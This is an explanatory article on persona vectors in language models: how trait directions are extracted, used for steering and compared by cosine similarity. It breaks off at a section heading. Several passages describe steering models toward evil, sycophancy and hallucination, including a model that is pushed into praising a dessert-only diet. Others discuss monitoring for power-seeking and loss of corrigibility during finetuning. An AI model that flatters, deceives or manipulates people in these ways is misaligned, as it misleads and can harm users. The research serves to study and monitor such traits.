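# Persona vectors and the dimensions of character in language models

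## What a trait direction is and how one is extracted

A persona vector is a direction in a language model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice, flattery or a tendency to make things up. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it produces an answer. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the term in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Researchers find the direction by comparing the model's activations when it shows the trait with its activations when it does not. They can then use the direction to measure how strongly an answer shows the trait. They can also strengthen the trait by adding the direction to the activations as the model writes, or weaken it by subtracting the direction.

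The method yields one direction per trait. Psychologists have long asked how many independent dimensions human personality has, and researchers can use trait directions to ask the same question about a language model. Its character might vary along a single dimension, with the well-behaved assistant at one end, or along several.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

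Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. This list passes through a stack of layers (Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 of them). Every layer has two parts: an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, a small network that works on one token at a time. Neither part replaces the list. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write the update at one layer, leaving out a normalisation step, as

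$$h' = h + \text{Attention}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation.

Because every layer adds to the same list of numbers, we can picture an activation as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions and ask whether particular directions in that space correspond to recognisable features. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper about which parts of a language model could count as a mind, describes the residual stream as organised around such directions. How far an activation lies along one of them reflects how salient the matching feature is at that point in the text. On this picture, sycophancy corresponds to a particular pattern of change across all the numbers in the list rather than to any single number.

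### Traits, roles and personas

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody has yet defined "persona" precisely for language models, and that recent papers use it interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". It helps to distinguish these terms, because whether there is one axis or several depends on what one is counting.

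A trait is a behavioural disposition, such as sycophancy. In practice, researchers define it with a plain-language description and a rubric for scoring how strongly an answer shows it. A role is a character that someone tells the model to play, such as a consultant or a ghost. A persona is the character the model is acting as at a given moment, and it combines many traits. Beckmann and Butlin reserve the word "persona" for profiles that have broadly coherent beliefs and values and are stable enough to recognise in another conversation. Their standard example is the helpful assistant that companies train models to be.

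Despite its name, a persona vector represents a trait rather than a whole persona. Researchers also compute vectors for whole roles. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did so for 275 roles, then applied the same procedure to 240 traits.

### Contrastive activation addition

The method derives directly from contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) presented in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. (The 2024 conference version gives the first author's surname as Rimsky, and many later papers cite it that way.) Turner and colleagues had earlier taken the difference between the activations for a single pair of prompts, but the results were unreliable. Panickssery and colleagues averaged the difference over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise.

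Each of their pairs consisted of one multiple-choice question, written out twice with a different answer letter at the end. One letter showed the behaviour in question and the other showed its opposite. Everything before the letter was identical, so subtracting one activation from the other at the position of the letter should cancel the subject matter and leave the behaviour:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in D} \left[a(p,c^+) - a(p,c^-)\right]$$

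Here *p* is a question, *c⁺* and *c⁻* are the two answer letters, *a* is the activation at a chosen layer and *D* is the set of pairs. The team computed a vector for each of seven behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination, refusal and survival instinct. They then added each vector, scaled by a multiplier, at every token after the user's prompt.

One of their examples concerns a user who proposes to eat nothing but dessert. Llama 2 7B called this a great idea when they added twice the sycophancy vector at layer 13. When they subtracted the same amount, it warned about sugar and recommended a balanced diet. The multiple-choice results were less consistent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the hallucination vector raised the average probability of the hallucinating answer from 0.54 to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42. The average probability of the sycophantic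 answer started at 0.63 and fell slightly whether they added or subtracted the sycophancy vector.

Contrastive activation addition needs a set of multiple-choice questions for every behaviour, but the pipeline from Chen and colleagues needs only a description of the trait. A language model writes everything else, and the activations come from whole written answers instead of a single letter. Chen and colleagues concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. According to Beckmann and Butlin, supplementary analyses added optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour.

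### The extraction recipe

Several groups have since rebuilt the pipeline. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) give one of the clearest accounts in *Neural Transparency*. They wanted to show people designing a chatbot what personality it was likely to have, and they studied traits including empathy in a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

They had another model, Claude Haiku 3.5, write five pairs of system prompts. A system prompt is the standing instruction a model receives before the user's first message. In one pair, the positive prompt asks for deep understanding and compassion, and the negative prompt asks for detachment and a focus only on facts. The same model wrote 40 situations that would bring out empathy or its absence, such as a close friend losing a job. Combining each of the ten prompts with each situation gives 400 answers. Chen and colleagues used 20 questions for extraction,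 which gives 200 answers. Izawa and colleagues tested the resulting vectors on another 20 questions that had not been used to extract them.

It does not seem to matter much which model writes the prompts. *PERSONA* (2026), by Feng, Zhao and colleagues, reports that vectors extracted using prompts from several models, including compact open ones, remained effective on the same target model.

Models do not always follow the prompt, so a separate judge model, usually GPT-4.1-mini, scores each answer from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (trait strongly present) or marks it as a refusal. It also scores coherence from 0 to 100, so that garbled text is not mistaken for evidence of the trait. To check the trait scores, Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave two people pairs of answers, one that the judge had scored below 20 and one above 70. Each rater agreed with the judge in 91% of cases overall, and least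 often on humour. This was an easy test because the scores were so far apart, but it supports using the judge to sort answers coarsely, which is all that extraction requires.

Karny and colleagues kept answers to a positive prompt if they scored above 50 on the trait and answers to a negative prompt if they scored below 50. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of steering in the writing and grading of short answers, also required answers to score at least 50 on coherence. Without the filter, refusals to be evil would count as examples of evil and pull the average towards ordinary behaviour. In some cases, the standard procedure has no positive examples left to average. Zeng, Emami and Choi report in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b refused to produce any when the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt.

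What remains is arithmetic. For each answer that passed, one averages the activations over all its tokens. One then averages over the answers on each side and subtracts:

$$v_{t,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D_t^+|}\sum_{x\in D_t^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_t^-|}\sum_{x\in D_t^-} h_\ell(x)$$

In this formula, *t* is the trait, *ℓ* is the layer, *D⁺* and *D⁻* are the answers with and without the trait, and *h(x)* is the average activation over the tokens of answer *x*.

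The calculation gives a separate vector for every layer, so researchers have to choose which one to use. Chen and colleagues tried every fourth layer. Izawa and colleagues report that the best layer in Qwen2.5-7B was 20, or 16 for hallucination, and that the best in Llama-3.1-8B was 16. *Persona Matters* followed a simpler rule and used a layer about halfway up the model for every trait.

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) call the difference in means the de facto standard for building such vectors. It requires no training, and in their view it assumes only that the target concept has a linear representation, meaning that it corresponds to a direction.

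### A worked example

Suppose each of a model's activations had only three numbers, and someone wanted to find the model's direction for sycophancy. Three answers come from prompts with instructions to flatter, and two from prompts with instructions to be honest. The first answer has two tokens, with activations (3, 1, 2) and (5, 1, 0), which average to (4, 1, 1). The activations for each of the other answers are averaged the same way.

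| Answer | Prompt asks for | Judge's trait score | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flattery | 85 | (4, 1, 1) |
| 2 | flattery | 70 | (4, 3, 1) |
| 3 | flattery | 20 | (1, 2, −2) |
| 4 | honesty | 5 | (0, 3, −2) |
| 5 | honesty | 10 | (2, 1, −4) |

The filter removes answer 3 because the model did not flatter despite the prompt. The two remaining flattering answers average to (4, 2, 1) and the two honest ones to (1, 2, −3). Subtracting the honest average from the flattering one gives the trait direction, (3, 0, 4), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5.

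The middle number varies from answer to answer, but it averages 2 on both sides, so it cancels out. It might track the topic, which is unrelated to sycophancy. If answer 3 had been kept, the direction would have been (2, 0, 3), with a length of about 3.6. It would have pointed nearly the same way but been considerably shorter.

Subtraction removes only what the two sides have in common. If flattering answers also tend to sound more excited than honest ones, the excitement ends up in the vector too. Kocielnik and colleagues caution that contrasting prompts can pick up features that vary alongside the intended one.

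### What evil, sycophancy and hallucination cover

All of this depends on the trait descriptions, which are more specific than the one-word labels suggest. Izawa and colleagues took their prompts for these traits from the repository that Chen and colleagues published, and they print the definitions in full.

The trait "evil" means actively seeking to harm, manipulate and cause suffering to humans out of malice and hatred. It includes using deception and cruelty as tools and taking satisfaction in human pain. A model that gives dangerous advice out of carelessness, or helps a criminal because he asked politely, is not evil in this sense.

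Sycophancy means putting the user's satisfaction first through praise and agreement, even when this makes the model's answers less accurate. The definition covers both flattering users and abandoning a position to match theirs, and a model could in principle do one without the other.

Hallucination here means inventing facts or details to appear knowledgeable or authoritative when the model lacks the information. This is narrower than the everyday use, which can cover any false statement by a language model, and it excludes honest mistakes. One of the prompts instructs the model to make up a plausible answer rather than admit uncertainty.

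The three definitions overlap. The definition of evil includes deception, and both sycophancy and hallucination involve giving up accuracy to create an impression. If the traits' directions resemble one another, some of the resemblance may come from the definitions rather than from how the model organises character.

### Steering

To steer a model is to add a multiple of a trait direction to the residual stream while the model generates text:

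$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, v_{t,\ell}$$

A positive *α* strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. In the toy model, take an activation of (1, 2, 0) and set *α* to 0.5. Half of (3, 0, 4) is (1.5, 0, 2), so the activation becomes (2.5, 2, 2). The later layers then process this new activation as they would any other.

The same *α* can be a nudge in one place and a violent shove in another, because activations differ greatly in size. Panickssery and colleagues note that the residual stream generally grows exponentially from layer to layer, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues found large differences between earlier and later stages of one model's training. The latter group therefore scaled the push to its surroundings:

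$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + c\,\mu_\ell\,\frac{v_{t,\ell}}{\lVert v_{t,\ell}\rVert}$$

Dividing the vector by its length gives a vector of length 1 in the same direction, here (0.6, 0, 0.8). The factor *μ* is the average length of activations at that layer, so *c* expresses the push as a fraction of a typical activation's length. If *μ* is 10 and *c* is 0.5, the push has length 5 and moves (1, 2, 0) to (4, 2, 4). Moskvoretskii and colleagues used large pushes on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public training checkpoints, setting *c* to 0.5 for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness and 0.3 for humour. Lu and colleagues scaled their steering similarly, using the average activation length they measured on a large set of real chats.

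Steering also tests the extraction, which is necessary because subtracting any two averages gives a vector, whether or not it represents the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared their trait vectors with random directions of the same length and with vectors made from the same answers after randomly flipping the "with trait" and "without trait" labels. Both controls barely changed the trait scores, except that they often lowered sycophancy, while the real vectors had effects three to ten times larger. This is good evidence that the method finds something specific to the trait.

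Steering a model too strongly along a trait direction makes its text incoherent. Izawa and colleagues found that coherence collapsed sooner when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. The collapse did not show up in the usual benchmarks. In their main test model, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within 0.5% of normal for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where the written answers were already incoherent. A steering result without a coherence score is therefore hard to interpret, since the judge may be rating incoherent text.

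### Projection

The same direction can serve as a gauge, with no change to the model at all. The projection of an activation onto a trait direction is the distance it reaches along that direction, and one computes it by multiplying matching numbers, adding up the products and dividing by the direction's length:

$$\text{projection} = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

For the toy sycophancy direction, the average flattering activation, (4, 2, 1), has a projection of (12 + 0 + 4)/5 = 3.2. The average honest activation, (1, 2, −3), has a projection of −1.8. A new answer with a projection of 2.9 looks much more like the flattering examples than the honest ones.

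Researchers have used this measurement at several scales. Panickssery and colleagues measured each token's similarity to a refusal vector and found high values, as expected, on phrases such as "I cannot help". Karny and colleagues projected the last token of a chatbot's system prompt to predict the chatbot's personality before it wrote anything. Lu and colleagues averaged projections over each turn of a conversation to track how far a model strayed from its usual persona.

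A high projection shows that an activation resembles those from answers with the trait, but finding out whether the direction produces the behaviour requires intervening on the activations.

### Measuring whether character has one axis or several

The best-known account of human personality has five dimensions, called the Big Five. They are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, broad factors that psychologists found by looking at which descriptions of people tend to go together. A questionnaire gives a person a score on each factor, such as 4.2 out of 5 for openness and 2.1 for neuroticism, and any one score is a weak predictor of the others. Researchers have used the factors as ready-made traits in work on language models. Zeng and colleagues extracted a vector for each of them, and Kocielnik and colleagues built a direction for risk-taking from a profile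 high in openness and extraversion and low in the other three. But factors that suit people may not suit a language model. Three kinds of measurement provide more direct evidence.

**Angles.** Cosine similarity measures how nearly two directions agree, whatever their lengths:

$$\cos(v,w) = \frac{v\cdot w}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors with opposite directions. The toy direction (3, 0, 4) has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with (0, 0, 2) and of 0 with (0, 1, 0). If character were a single axis, every pair of trait directions would have a similarity near 1 or −1. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a similarity within a few hundredths of 0, so even a value of 0.3 is unlikely to be due to chance.

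One possible explanation is that the trait directions are measured from a similar baseline. The negative prompts that Izawa and colleagues print all begin by telling the model that it is a helpful assistant, whatever the trait. Suppose the average activations for evil, sycophantic and helpful answers are orthogonal, at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the helpful average from the other two gives trait directions of (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.5, only because the same average was subtracted from both. Real negative prompts differ somewhat from trait to trait, so the effect may be smaller. Still, a moderate similarity between the directions for two bad traits is weak evidence that the model represents them as the same trait.

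**Shared components.** Cosines compare directions two at a time. Principal component analysis takes a set of vectors and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. For the four vectors (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), the squares of the first coordinate average 9 and those of the second average 1. The first component therefore lies along the first coordinate and explains 90% of the variance, and the second component explains the other 10%.

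Applied to hundreds of role or trait vectors, the method yields what Lu and colleagues call a persona space. Its leading component lies close to their Assistant Axis, which is the mean activation of the default assistant minus the mean of the vectors for fully played roles. The case for several axes rather than one would be stronger if the variation were spread over many components than if a single component dominated. The analysis begins by subtracting the average of all the vectors, which removes whatever they share. In the example with evil and sycophancy, this would remove the common −1 in the last place. The angles between the original vectors still reflect what they share, so angles and components can give different impressions of the same set of vectors.

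**Effects of steering.** Another measurement is to push a model along the direction for one trait and have the judge score the others. If there were only one axis, pushing on evil would shift sycophancy, rudeness and every other trait in fixed proportion. If traits were independent, the other scores would not change. This is the only one of the three measurements that looks at behaviour, and its result can't be predicted from geometry alone. The layers above the point of intervention transform their input nonlinearly, so two directions at right angles in layer 20 can still influence the same sentence. The scores are also hard to interpret because a malicious answer is usually rude too, and a rise in both scores may reflect what "malicious" and "rude" mean more than how the model works. All three measurements rely on the assumption that each trait has a single direction, which experiments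 with other kinds of prompt have put in some doubt.

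## How similar the directions for different traits are

Published cosine similarities between directions for different traits range in absolute value from near 0, as expected if the traits were independent, to about 0.75, which is below the 1 expected if they all lay on a single axis. Much of this spread comes from differences in how the directions were extracted.

### Overlap among the Big Five

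Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, give a full table for the Big Five. For each trait, they had a model read 5,000 high-trait and 5,000 low-trait texts from Big5-Chat, a labeled dataset, rather than asking it to act out the trait. At every layer, they subtracted the average activation for the low texts from the average for the high ones. They then combined the layers into one direction per trait, giving more weight to layers that separated high from low well.

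| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.334 | | | |
| Extraversion | 0.246 | 0.036 | | |
| Neuroticism | −0.554 | −0.411 | −0.456 | |
| Openness | 0.373 | 0.334 | 0.682 | −0.479 |

Bhandari and colleagues do not name the model behind the table, but their main model is Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The largest value in the table, 0.682 for openness and extraversion, corresponds to an angle of 47 degrees. A step of length 1 along the openness direction is therefore also a step of 0.68 along the extraversion direction. They point out that psychologists also find a correlation between these two traits in people.

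All the negative similarities involve neuroticism. If we reverse its direction, so that it represents emotional stability, all ten similarities become positive, with an average of 0.39. All five directions then point broadly towards what most people would consider a good personality. However, a single shared component can't explain the whole table. Extraversion and conscientiousness have similarities of −0.456 and −0.411 with neuroticism. If one component were responsible for both values, the similarity between extraversion and conscientiousness would be at least 0.456 × 0.411, or about 0.19, but the measured value is 0.036.

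*PERSONA* describes its own Big Five vectors as approximately orthogonal. It has ten of them, one for each end of each factor, such as "outgoing" and "solitary" for extraversion. The team extracted them with the pipeline from Chen and colleagues and chose layer 20 after testing five layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Vectors for opposite ends of one factor have strongly negative similarities, as they should. But an appendix also lists large values between vectors from different factors:

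| Pair | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.751 |
| Calm and careless | −0.714 |
| Outgoing and careless | 0.635 |
| Nervous and careless | 0.601 |

Two directions with a similarity of 0.751 are 41 degrees apart, so "approximately orthogonal" describes these pairs poorly. It describes some other pairs better. For example, the "inventive" vector has little overlap with "nervous" or "careless".

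*PERSONA* attributes the overlaps to stereotypes in the training data, where calm people are often reliable and outgoing people often impulsive. Some vectors, such as those for calm and dependable, may also be similar partly because they point towards the way the model already behaves. Before any steering, the judge scored the model at 96.1 out of 100 for calm and 93.5 for dependable, but 13.0 for nervous and 2.8 for careless. Both explanations could be true, and the cosines alone can't distinguish between them.

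Both sets of Big Five results have neuroticism opposed to conscientiousness, but they conflict on extraversion. Bhandari and colleagues find almost no relation between extraversion and conscientiousness, while in *PERSONA* the similarity of 0.635 between "outgoing" and "careless" implies a strong opposition. "Outgoing" and "nervous" in *PERSONA* each lie within about 53 degrees of "careless", so the angle between them is at most 104 degrees and their similarity is at least −0.24. Bhandari and colleagues report a lower value, −0.456, for extraversion and neuroticism. Both teams used differences of means, so the choice of model, texts and trait descriptions can evidently change which traits have similar directions.

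### Similarities across hundreds of traits

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, extracted 385 trait directions from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gives 73,920 pairs to compare, whereas five factors give only ten. Each trait is a scale between two poles, such as joyful and miserable. The researchers told the model to be a fictional character known for one pole, such as the cunning Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, and to describe what it would do in situations designed to separate the poles. After the usual filtering, they subtracted one pole's average activation from the other's to get the trait's direction.

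The mean cosine similarity over all the pairs is 0.003, but this mean is almost useless for measuring how much the traits overlap, because the order of each trait's poles is a convention. Writing "miserable–joyful" instead of "joyful–miserable" reverses the direction and changes the sign of every similarity that involves it. Large positive and negative similarities can therefore cancel out, so a mean near zero doesn't show that the traits are independent.

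The first principal component of the 385 trait directions explains 36.6% of their variance. If the directions have roughly equal lengths, their root-mean-square similarity must be at least 0.36, which is close to the average size of the similarities for the Big Five.

Geng and colleagues also checked whether the pattern of overlaps resembles human judgement. They used 77.4 million ratings of fictional characters by online volunteers to calculate how strongly each pair of traits correlated across 2,000 characters. The correlation between these values and the model's overlaps was 0.77, so the model's directions for two traits tend to be similar when people tend to see both traits in the same characters.

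The character names might inflate this agreement, because the prompts name characters from the same set that the volunteers rated. When the team left the names out, the correlation on a matched set of 220 traits fell from 0.775 to 0.635, so the names contribute to the agreement, but most of it remained without them.

A shared helpful-assistant baseline is also unlikely to explain these overlaps. Geng and colleagues compared one acted character with another, which should largely cancel out both the baseline and the general effect of playing a role, but substantial overlaps remained.

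### Traits relevant to safety

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They wanted a fixed set of directions for detecting when further training was making a model dangerous. They used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families.

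In every model, directions in the desirable group had positive similarities with one another, as did directions in the undesirable group. Similarities between the two groups ranged from −0.20 to −0.45. One would expect this pattern if each direction contained a moderate amount of a common good-to-bad component. If all the directions lay on a single axis, the similarities between groups would be −1.

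The prompts may have contributed to the pattern. For harmlessness, the positive prompt describes a safe and responsible AI, and the negative prompt tells the model that it has no safety constraints. Such a contrast includes the difference between an ordinary assistant and an unrestricted one, whichever trait the researchers want to measure. Nghiem and colleagues also measured activations at the last token before the answer, where the system prompt's content may matter more than the reply's style.

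Direct figures are harder to find for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Izawa and colleagues re-extracted the directions for all three, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues re-extracted those for evil and sycophancy. Neither group reports the cosine similarities between traits in its main results, but both report some indirect evidence.

Izawa and colleagues found that, in each model, the same three attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer) contributed most to the directions for all six traits they studied, which included humour and passion as well as the three above. These heads were in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B. The traits therefore have a common source in the model, but their directions need not be similar. In Qwen2.5-7B, three heads can write to a space of up to 384 dimensions, which is large enough to hold many directions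 at right angles to each other.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tracked their trait vectors through a model's training and plotted them on a two-dimensional map. Evil and impoliteness moved in parallel, so the team suggested that the two representations might be intertwined. This is weaker evidence than a cosine similarity would be, because reducing vectors from thousands of dimensions to two can distort the distances between them.

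*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared the evil and hallucination vectors with features found by a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a network that learns to break down the activations of two models into one list of features, many of which people can interpret. The evil vector aligned with features for violence, manipulation and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. One feature, for elaborate philosophical or dramatic prose, was among the ten closest to each vector. The paper suggests that it might be a general role-playing feature.

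If so, part of the similarity between evil and hallucination would come from theatrical writing rather than from anything moral the two traits share. This part can't be large, though, because no feature had a similarity above 0.380 with any trait vector. One shared feature can therefore add at most 0.380 × 0.380, or about 0.14, to the cosine between two traits.

### Sycophancy and the HEXACO factors

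Sycophancy might also be a mixture of more basic traits. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025) tested this idea in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*. They used HEXACO, an alternative to the Big Five whose six factors are honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. They wrote 200 pairs of contrasting texts for each factor and 200 for sycophancy, and used contrastive activation addition to extract directions from the middle layers of four small models. Two were from the Llama 3.2 family and two from Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

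The sycophancy direction was most similar to extraversion and had little or no similarity to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. This counts against one of the paper's illustrative formulas, in which sycophancy is agreeableness minus conscientiousness. Under that formula, sycophancy would have a similarity of about −0.7 with conscientiousness if the agreeableness and conscientiousness directions were at right angles and contributed equally.

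Jain and colleagues also found a notable correlation between the directions for sycophancy and honesty-humility, which is odd because HEXACO describes people who score low on honesty-humility as flatterers. They suggest that modesty, one part of the factor, might encourage sycophancy. Their texts for the two traits may also sound alike. They say the datasets need more varied language and styles to reduce the entanglement between directions.

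The study is a short report of preliminary results. It gives the similarities only as bar charts, and testing whether combining the directions changes a model's behaviour is left for future work. The results show that sycophancy and agreeableness do not share the same direction, at least in these models, but they do not establish that sycophancy is made of extraversion.

### Directions from regression

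Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, used a different method and got a very different result. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, giving a rating and a short in-character explanation for every item. They used the ratings to score each character on the five traits, and the explanations as a description of the character's personality.

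They then gave the model these descriptions along with ten ordinary requests, some of which invited a personal answer and some of which, such as naming the primary colours, did not. They recorded the activations and used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait score:

$$s = w \cdot a + b + \varepsilon$$

Here *s* is the score, *a* is the average activation for all characters with that score, *b* is a constant and *ε* is the error. The weights *w* form the trait direction.

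The directions for different traits were nearly orthogonal. Frising and Balcells show this in a colour chart for layer 18, without printing the values, and report that other layers behaved the same way. For each trait, the direction computed from prompt activations was reasonably similar to the one computed from answer activations. They also took adjectives that psychologists associate with high or low levels of each trait and projected their activations onto the directions. This separated the two groups cleanly, so the directions capture something about personality beyond the questionnaire.

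### Why the methods give different answers

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Model and layer | What is compared | Activations used | Similarities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (main model), layers combined | Texts high and low in a trait | Last token of each text | −0.554 to 0.682 |
| *PERSONA* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, layer 20 | Answers to opposing prompts | The model's answers | Up to 0.751 across factors |
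| Geng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, layer 20 | Characters at opposite poles | Average over each answer | Mean 0.003, with arbitrary signs |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Four models of 7–9 billion parameters, one layer each | Prompts for and against a trait | Last token before the answer | −0.20 to −0.45 between good and bad traits |
| Jain and colleagues | Four models of 0.5–3 billion parameters, middle layers | Pairs of contrasting texts | Not specified | Charts only |
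| Frising and Balcells | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 18 | Characters with different scores, by regression | Prompt, last prompt token and answer | Near 0, chart only |

The most important difference is between subtracting means and using regression. Subtracting means keeps a trait's side effects, such as a change in tone or length or a departure from the model's usual manner. Regression finds the combination of numbers that best predicts the trait's score, and it gives little weight to anything that also varies for other reasons.

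Suppose, for example, that an activation has three numbers. The first depends only on openness and the second only on extraversion. The third tracks how lively the writing is, which increases with both traits and also depends on the topic. If activations average (1, 0, 1) for answers high in openness and (−1, 0, −1) for answers low in openness, the difference of means is (2, 0, 2). For extraversion, it is (0, 2, 2). The cosine similarity between the two differences is 4/8, or 0.5, entirely because of the third number.

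Regression gives a different result from the same activations. The first number already predicts openness perfectly, and using the third would only add errors from extraversion and the topic. The direction is therefore (1, 0, 0) for openness and (0, 1, 0) for extraversion, and their similarity is 0.

The general relationship between the two methods is

$$w = \Sigma^{-1} c$$

where *c* lists how strongly each number in the activation varies with the trait score, and *Σ* records how the numbers vary with one another. A difference of means points along *c* when the only comparison is between high and low scores. Multiplying by the inverse of *Σ* corrects for variation that the numbers share, and this correction can remove an overlap that is plainly visible in *c*.

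Both directions in the example are valid, because the traits share an effect on the writing but can still be told apart. Nearly orthogonal regression directions therefore don't show that traits are expressed independently, since they would appear even in a model where every trait changed the tone of the text in the same way. So the results of Frising and Balcells are compatible with those of Bhandari and colleagues.

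This regression also has too few data points to determine the directions precisely. Each trait has ten items rated from 1 to 5, so a character's total can take at most 41 values. Frising and Balcells averaged the activations of all characters with the same score, which leaves at most 41 data points per regression, while an activation in Llama 3.3 70B has more than 8,000 numbers. Many different sets of weights will therefore fit the scores perfectly. Whichever set the software selects will also fit some of the noise, and noise that differs from trait to trait pushes the directions towards right angles. The test with adjectives shows that the directions contain more than noise, but not how much the noise reduced their similarity.

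Differences of means have the opposite weakness, since shared side effects can make traits look more alike than they are. Forcing the vectors to be orthogonal removes the overlap, but Bhandari and colleagues found that this made steering much less effective. At least some of what the vectors share seems to help produce the traits.

### A single direction for personality?

Frising and Balcells present their findings as evidence against the idea of a single global direction for personality. They attribute this idea to an earlier paper by Rumi Allbert, James Wiles and Vlad Grankovsky, *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2025), which worked with adjectives that were either present or absent in the prompt.

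To compare the two views, Frising and Balcells applied singular value decomposition to their own activations. Like principal component analysis, this method finds the direction of greatest variation without using the trait scores. Its directions for different traits tended to line up, which fits the idea of a global direction. However, at the last token of the prompt they were almost at right angles to the directions from regression. They also failed to steer the model reliably when it had to choose statements that described its own level of extraversion, whereas one set of regression directions succeeded. Frising and Balcells conclude that personality has several nearly orthogonal axes and that the direction of greatest variation is not one of them.

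The evidence weakens the case for treating the direction of greatest variation as personality. The similarity of these directions across traits also gives little support for a global axis. The same 406 characters supplied the activations for every trait, so a method that ignores the trait scores will tend to find the same direction each time. That direction could reflect the length of the descriptions or the kind of story a character comes from.

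The near-right angles are weaker evidence for several independent axes than they seem, because regression can hide a component that all the traits share. Frising and Balcells acknowledge that it is still an open question whether personality consists of independent factors or of a shared structure with small deviations for each trait. Computing the directions as differences of means for the same characters would help to decide, but they compared only regression and singular value decomposition.

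## The main axes found across hundreds of roles and traits

Lu and colleagues measured how many dimensions a large set of characters occupies, which comparing trait directions in pairs does not show. They analyzed 275 roles and, separately, 240 traits, and found that a few principal components account for most of the variation. For roles, the leading component runs from fantastical characters to ones that resemble a model's default assistant. Other researchers have since used different lists of roles and found different leading components, so the result depends partly on which characters are listed.

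### Mapping 275 roles

Lu and colleagues studied three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up the list of roles with help from Claude Sonnet 4. The list includes occupations, such as consultant and engineer, and non-human characters, such as ghost, hive and leviathan. They also used Claude to write five system prompts for each role and to produce 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?"

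The team asked every role the same questions under each of its five prompts, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They also collected 1,200 answers from the default assistant, using either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, then labelled a role as fully played if the model took on the character without mentioning that it was an AI, and as somewhat played if the model still identified itself as an AI but showed some of the character's attributes. For example, an AI that describes itself as altruistic is somewhat playing the altruist. Answers in which the model refused or did not take on the role were dropped.

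For each role, the researchers averaged the activations of the two groups separately and kept any average based on at least ten answers. One role could therefore produce two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". This gave 448 vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama, all from each model's middle layer. A role vector is a plain average, without the opposite subtracted as it is for a trait vector. Instead, the researchers subtracted the mean of all the role vectors from each one before running principal component analysis.

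Explaining 70% of the variance took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. These numbers are small for vectors with thousands of entries, which is why persona space is described as low-dimensional.

Persona space covers only part of the variation in a model's activations. Its components explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance, depending on the model, across 18,777 assistant responses from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects the content and syntax of the responses. Some of the variance the components explain may reflect content too. For example, a page of code and a love poem could differ along a component that separates engineers from bards, even if the default assistant wrote both.

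### What the components represent

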